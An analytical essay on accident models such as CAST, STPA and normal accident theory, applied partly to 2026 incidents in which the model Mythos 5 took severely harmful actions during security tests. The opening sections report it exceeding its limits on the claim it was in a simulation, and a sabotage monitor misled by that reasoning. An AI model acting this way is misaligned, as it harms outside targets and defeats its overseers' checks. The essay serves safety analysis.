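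The version without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the version without the tasks for release, but now calls removing them a mistake based on imperfect information and says it probably contributed to the model's unusual behaviour.

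In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider set of such tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This is reasonable evidence that training matters, but Anthropic found no single root cause, and CAST does not require one. A CAST analysis only has to show that the choice made sense given the available feedback, and that the feedback was poor. Before the incidents, Anthropic's audits had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits.

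The same reasoning also weakened a higher-level control. Anthropic later ran the transcripts through an automated monitor designed to detect sabotage and unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it classified the activity as allowed based on the model's claims to be in a simulation. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about 50%. The two physicists missed the same errors because they were busy on the same days, whereas here one layer's mistake became part of the next layer's input.

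### Remedies for the connection, the model and the links between them

The failed connection calls for better containment. Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for outside testers require a sealed network by default and a configuration check before every evaluation. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because someone could register a matching domain at any time.

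The fault in the models calls for changes to training and audits. Anthropic is removing training tasks that models can complete only by cheating, and adding more in which the right response is to stop. In a simulated replication of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are hard to interpret because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, and because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct. Even so, relying on the newer models alone would be unsafe. UK AISI says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

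Other remedies address the links between controllers. Anthropic now tells testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open, even though a statement that the model has no internet access would then be false. But a model may not keep following an instruction it was given only once. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before an action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

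A working way for the model to quit would also help. When researchers changed the research model's instructions so that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it abandoned the exercise in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Changing the instructions would have cost far less than training a new model. An analyst who asked only whether the network was sealed or the model well behaved would probably miss this fix, but one using CAST would also ask which safe actions were available to each controller.

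Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor would have helped to catch Mythos 5, but it would have made the research model's attack harder to detect, because the monitor flagged that attack only after the model described the harm in its reasoning. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases but would cause more false alarms. Security exercises already produce many false alarms because the models are supposed to attack something.

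### Looking for hazards before a loss

Analysts can use STPA to ask many of the same questions before anything has gone wrong. Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in a 2018 handbook. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and works out scenarios that could lead to each one.

For the security tests, an analyst might start with the action "tell the model that it has no internet access", which is unsafe if the model does have access. She would then ask how staff could come to tell the model this when it was false. The testing firm might change the network, or the two firms might understand the set-up differently. In either case, she would require somebody to test the connection before each run. These scenarios are easy to choose after the event. A real analysis would produce many others, and the company would still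 have to decide which ones deserved attention.

Researchers have applied STPA to AI several times, mostly on paper. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative model, covering the development process as well as the finished product. The main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations, which they turned into a guideline called PHASE. They argue that the method can find hazards that build up from several minor issues, and can trace each harm to the people able to reduce it. The case studies show that analysts can apply the method to AI, but do not measure whether it prevents harm.

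Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from a published safety argument for a hypothetical language-model agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive information. He derived unsafe control actions and explored scenarios for some of them. He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of existing safeguards. Because the agent was hypothetical, nobody could compare his scenarios with real failures.

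Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to analyze a coding agent and pointed to slow monitoring as a danger. They had no operational data, but the 2026 incidents provide some. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Mythos 5 decided to publish its software at about action 67 and succeeded at about action 1,400. A monitor that lagged by several hundred actions could still have stopped this run in time, whereas a trading program can ruin a firm before anyone can shut it off.

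## Can systemic models be tested, and do they lead to action?

CAST could accommodate everything investigators found about the 2026 break-ins, from the open connection to the models' recklessness. Critics see this flexibility as a weakness, because an accident model that fits every accident may not explain any of them. They also object that experts classify the same accident differently, that systemic models give little practical guidance, and that blaming complexity can excuse managers who ignored a known danger.

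### Accidents that fit the theory afterwards

Perrow's theory of normal accidents is the easiest to criticize as untestable, because an investigator can find complexity and tight coupling after almost any disaster in a large system. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove it wrong. A system that has never had a normal accident may still have one later. Whether an accident counts as normal also depends on how the analyst defines the system. For example, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that the interface between two parts can count as a part. An analyst who counts it that way can classify a failed interaction as a failed component.

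The claim that accidents are "inevitable" is hard to test, largely because it sets no time limit. Suppose a plant has a 0.1% chance of a normal accident each year. It would have a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one, so a clean record would prove very little. But 100 such plants running for 30 years would together have only a 5% chance of avoiding one. Researchers could therefore test a claim about the rate of accidents, but not a claim that one will happen eventually. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, cite earlier work by Shrivastava and others, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" because the accident may take longer to happen than the system will last.

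Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that the theory's concepts are too ill-defined to show which accidents it covers. He also argues that it covers very few and is wrong in some crucial respects. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, replies that a category can be useful even if people argue about borderline cases, and that a theory can be right about a small class of accidents. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the theory covers few accidents, but it does not provide a test for deciding which ones it covers.

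Perrow applied the label "normal accident" sparingly. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he withheld it from the 2008 financial crisis because, he argued, key people knew what risks they were imposing on others. He called such behaviour "knowing malfeasance", as quoted in a book review on Econlib. He accepted that finance was complex and tightly coupled, but thought this only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive. Two other chapters in the same book disagree. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) treats unusually high mortgage defaults as a component failure that spread through a complex, tightly coupled system. *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010) also calls the crisis a normal accident, although it traces the complexity and coupling to political and regulatory decisions.

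Perrow's refusal shows that his theory does not fit every case, since evidence that decision-makers knew the danger can rule a case out. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can exclude disasters that came with clear warnings and say that any system with a clean record has not had its accident yet.

A fairer test would classify systems before anything goes wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy attempt this for AI with a framework, based partly on Perrow's work, for judging a system's risks from its properties. They also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. That supports their interest in accidents, but a list of failures cannot test Perrow's theory because it leaves out the systems that ran without trouble. Researchers would have to score both failed and trouble-free systems without knowing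 their records, then compare accidents per hour or per task.

Other accident models can be put in a form that evidence could count against, though some more easily than others:

| Model | Claim | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Root-cause chain | Removing the first event prevents the loss | The same loss happens again without that event |
| Swiss cheese | Losses pass through gaps in the defences | Well-maintained extra defences regularly make losses more frequent |
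| Normal accident theory | Complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents of this kind | Systems scored in advance as complex and tightly coupled have no more of them than other systems |
| STAMP | Losses result from inadequate control | A loss happens although every necessary constraint was in force |
| FRAM | Ordinary variations combine to cause losses | Nearly all losses trace back to one large deviation |

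The finding in the STAMP row is almost impossible to make, because after any loss an analyst can name a constraint that would have prevented it. That makes STAMP's claim close to a definition. STAMP may still be useful, but evidence for it has to come from the methods built on it. Researchers can check whether teams that use CAST or STPA find dangerous conditions that other teams miss, and whether anyone then removes those conditions.

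Silvast and Kelman make a similar distinction between truth and usefulness. They recommend teaching Perrow's perspective even if it is a truism, because society builds dangerous systems as if it were false.

### Experts who disagree about the same case

Experts disagree about whether air traffic control is a complex, tightly coupled system. Researchers on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, presented it as one that still runs safely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that it is neither complex nor tightly coupled. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors with carefully limited hand-overs, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. The same safety record therefore counts against Perrow's theory if the first classification is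 right, but supports it if the second is.

Experts also disagree about how to classify individual accidents. Perrow included the DC-10 airliner's faulty cargo doors among his examples, but Downer says the door latch was a single point of failure and therefore a component failure in Perrow's own terms. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Hopkins questions the case from which Perrow developed the theory. Perrow did not count Chernobyl as a normal accident, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes it partly to interactions between components that were operating as their designers had imagined.

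Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The Complexity of Failure*, question whether an investigation can produce the "true story" of an accident. An investigator can share that doubt and still reject accounts that contradict the records.

Disagreement about what to call a problem does little harm if everyone recommends the same change. Leveson and the chairman of the investigation board disagreed about whether the Mars lander's software had failed, but adding one line of code would have satisfied them both. Disagreement matters more when analysts list different hazards, which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledged could happen with their coding agent.

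Suppose two analysts each list 20 hazards in the same design, and eight hazards appear on both lists, so together they have found 32. Each analyst found 40% of the hazards on the other's list. If they worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, each list contains about 40% of all the hazards, which means there are about 50 in total and both analysts missed about 18. A company that hired only one analyst would not have this evidence that its list was incomplete.

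But two analysts with the same training may agree closely and still overlook the same hazards, just as two busy physicists missed the same errors. If these two analysts had agreed on 18 of their 20 hazards, the same calculation would give an estimated total of only about 22, however many both had missed. A good test of a method therefore compares the analysts' results with each other and with something they did not know, such as the cause of a later loss.

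### Leveson against FRAM and the Swiss cheese model

Supporters of systemic models also criticise each other. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that FRAM produces a specification of a system's functions and the links between them, which someone must then analyse by other means, so it is not itself an analysis method. She considers it almost identical to SADT, a diagramming technique from the 1960s that engineers found impractical for complex real-time systems. She also argues that FRAM is still linear, because variation in one function affects the next.

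The San Francisco blackout supports part of this criticism. An analyst who used only the FRAM diagram would not have known whether Waymo needed 50% more staff or ten times as many.

Leveson's other objections are less convincing. She says that Hollnagel's approach ignores hardware and software, but his description of FRAM allows a machine to carry out a function. She also asks how combined adjustments could explain a crash caused by leaking brake fluid. They probably could not, and this would refute a claim that all accidents result from combined adjustments, but a method can be worth using without suiting every accident. Leveson acknowledges that she has no experience with FRAM and could find no published example of its use on a complex real system.

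She is just as critical of the Swiss cheese model, which she regards as the old chain of events drawn differently. She objects that it treats the layers of defence as independent, when a budget cut can weaken them all at once. This is a good argument against multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance of an accident, but such a cut can already be one of the latent conditions in Reason's model.

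Williams and Yampolskiy recount that Shrivastava and colleagues used the model's shifting holes to reconcile Perrow's view with that of the researchers on high-reliability organisations. An organisation may work safely for years while its staff gradually depart from written procedures to save time. This does little harm as long as there is slack, but if an emergency removes it, staff are no longer prepared for the tightly coupled work that the procedures were written for.

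On this account, high-reliability theory describes the years of safe operation and normal accident theory describes the collapse. The account also suggests looking for a gap between what the procedures require and what people do before an accident happens. The Swiss cheese diagram does not explain how that gap grows, but managers can use it as a reminder to look for it. Larouzee makes a stronger claim in the model's defence, that it has systemic features.

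### Dangers that people knew about

Kroll and colleagues favour a systems approach and accept that parts that each work properly can combine to cause a disaster. But they call it a misconception that catastrophes are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. In the disasters they review, the dangers were well known beforehand, and social, political or economic pressures kept organisations from acting.

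Before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, a few engineers repeatedly warned that the cold increased the risk of failure. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates could reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

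A better map of interactions would have done little for either organisation, because both already had the important information. The people who held it lacked the power or the incentive to change the decision. Appointing an official critic may not solve this problem. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or colleagues saw it as a formality.

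Downer describes a kind of accident that even a willing organisation could not have prevented. He calls it an epistemic accident because it results from a belief about the technology that was wrong, although people had good reasons to hold it. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant died.

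Boeing had designed the fuselage to tear safely. Metal straps divided the skin into ten-inch panels, so a rupture would open like a flap and release the pressure without spreading. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers expected inspectors to find fatigue cracks long before they reached that length. In one test, Boeing pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its design life, and found no major cracks.

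But the test section was new, properly bonded and dry. The aircraft was 19 years old, had flawed bonding and flew in warm, salty air. Salt water seeped between the metal sheets and corroded them, and tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets. These cracks then suddenly joined into one more than 40 inches long, which the straps could not stop.

Normal and epistemic accidents both surprise people, but they call for different responses. A normal accident is unlikely to happen twice because it depends on a rare coincidence, while an epistemic accident will probably happen again until someone corrects the mistaken belief behind it. Two de Havilland Comet airliners were lost in the first four months of 1954 before investigators discovered that stress at the corners of their square windows was causing cracks. Engineers therefore learn more from epistemic accidents and have reason to ground similar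 aircraft after the first one.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, result from organisational errors, and claims only that some do not. Even the cause of the Aloha accident is disputed. Official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, while the airline replied that the aircraft had met all the relevant requirements. Downer expects some knowledgeable readers to prefer a more conventional explanation.

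Telling the two kinds apart afterwards is harder, because a large organisation has warnings about almost everything. Dulac and colleagues report that at any time the shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed flights despite unresolved problems, for just over 4,000 highly critical components. If each waiver concerned a different component, an investigator would find documented warnings for about three quarters of the components, regardless of which one had destroyed the shuttle.

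A warning in the files is therefore weak evidence that managers ignored a known danger. The evidence is stronger if the warning was about that specific danger and someone could reasonably have acted on it. The Challenger engineers' warning meets both conditions, because they named the cold as the problem and managers could have waited for a warmer day. Most of the 3,000 waivers would not meet them, because fixing everything first would have meant never flying.

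Kroll and colleagues also argue that AI is less novel than people think, and that old lessons about rushed schedules and suppressed bad news apply to it. Their argument is convincing for organisational causes, which do not depend on the technology. But Downer expects more epistemic accidents in highly innovative systems, because engineers have less experience to draw on. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials partly because they would lose the benefit of decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails. AI companies replace their models much more often, so they should expect epistemic accidents as well as familiar management failures.

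### Turning an analysis into a safer system

Hopkins thinks normal accident theory has very limited relevance to policy. Perrow advises against building the most dangerous systems, but this gives engineers little to do once such a system exists.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

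But engineers can often make a system safer and simpler at the same time. They can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or use connectors that make it harder to wire two parts together incorrectly. They also don't need to predict every accident, because some protections, such as lifeboats, are useful whatever the cause.

Many such remedies follow from Perrow's two dimensions. Air traffic controllers already loosen coupling by keeping aircraft apart. For American finance, *The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* recommends keeping the system complex and innovative but with much less coupling. This is more specific than advice to prevent the next crisis, although regulators would still have to work out which links to loosen and what that would cost.

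Older methods can also produce results that are hard to act on. Leveson describes a fault tree analysis of one aircraft's integrated avionics that ran to more than 2,000 pages. Another older technique, which lists how each part can fail and the effects of each failure, identified 40,000 critical items on the space shuttle. According to Leveson, this analysis still omitted design errors and poor management decisions, including the causes that investigators later gave for the two shuttle losses.

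STPA includes such causes, but its longer list of scenarios helps more when engineers can choose well from it. Suppose STPA produces 200 scenarios, including the one that will cause the next loss, while a fault tree produces 40 without it. If the company can fix only 20 and picks them at random, it has a 10% chance of preventing the loss with STPA and no chance with the fault tree. If engineers can first narrow the STPA list to 50 without dropping the scenario that will cause the loss, the chance rises to 40%.

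Leveson considers the probabilities of such accidents unknowable, and she developed STAMP partly to avoid relying on them. Her scepticism is reasonable for an event that has never happened. But scenarios are hard to rank without probabilities, and a company with a limited budget still has to decide which dangers to address first. It can use rough measures instead, such as how severe the loss would be and how cheaply a design change would remove the hazard.

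Research summarised by Kroll and colleagues suggests that people who build AI systems also struggle to connect controls on individual components with hazards in the whole system, find internal safety tools hard to use, and feel held back by their organisations' structures and incentives. A better method could help with the first two problems, but it would not give a safety engineer the authority to delay a product.

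Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP, but warn that a careful analysis can also create false confidence, because people may assume a system that passes it is safe. The analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst has drawn, and they think this mistake becomes more likely as the model inside that boundary becomes more detailed. For example, if an analyst of the 2026 security tests had modeled the network as having no internet connection, the result could have been wrong even if every later step was correct.

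The best example Kroll and colleagues give of a practice that changes decisions is the "error budget", which many large internet platforms use. It limits how unreliable a service can become before its team has to delay new features. A target of 99.9% availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The budget works largely because managers commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. They can often still override it, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

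Managers could make the same commitment before an STPA begins by stating which kinds of finding would stop a launch. However, a company has a stronger reason to keep to an error budget, because downtime costs it money. If a hazard mainly threatens outsiders, as in the security tests, the company has less reason to keep its commitment, and a regulator may have to enforce it.
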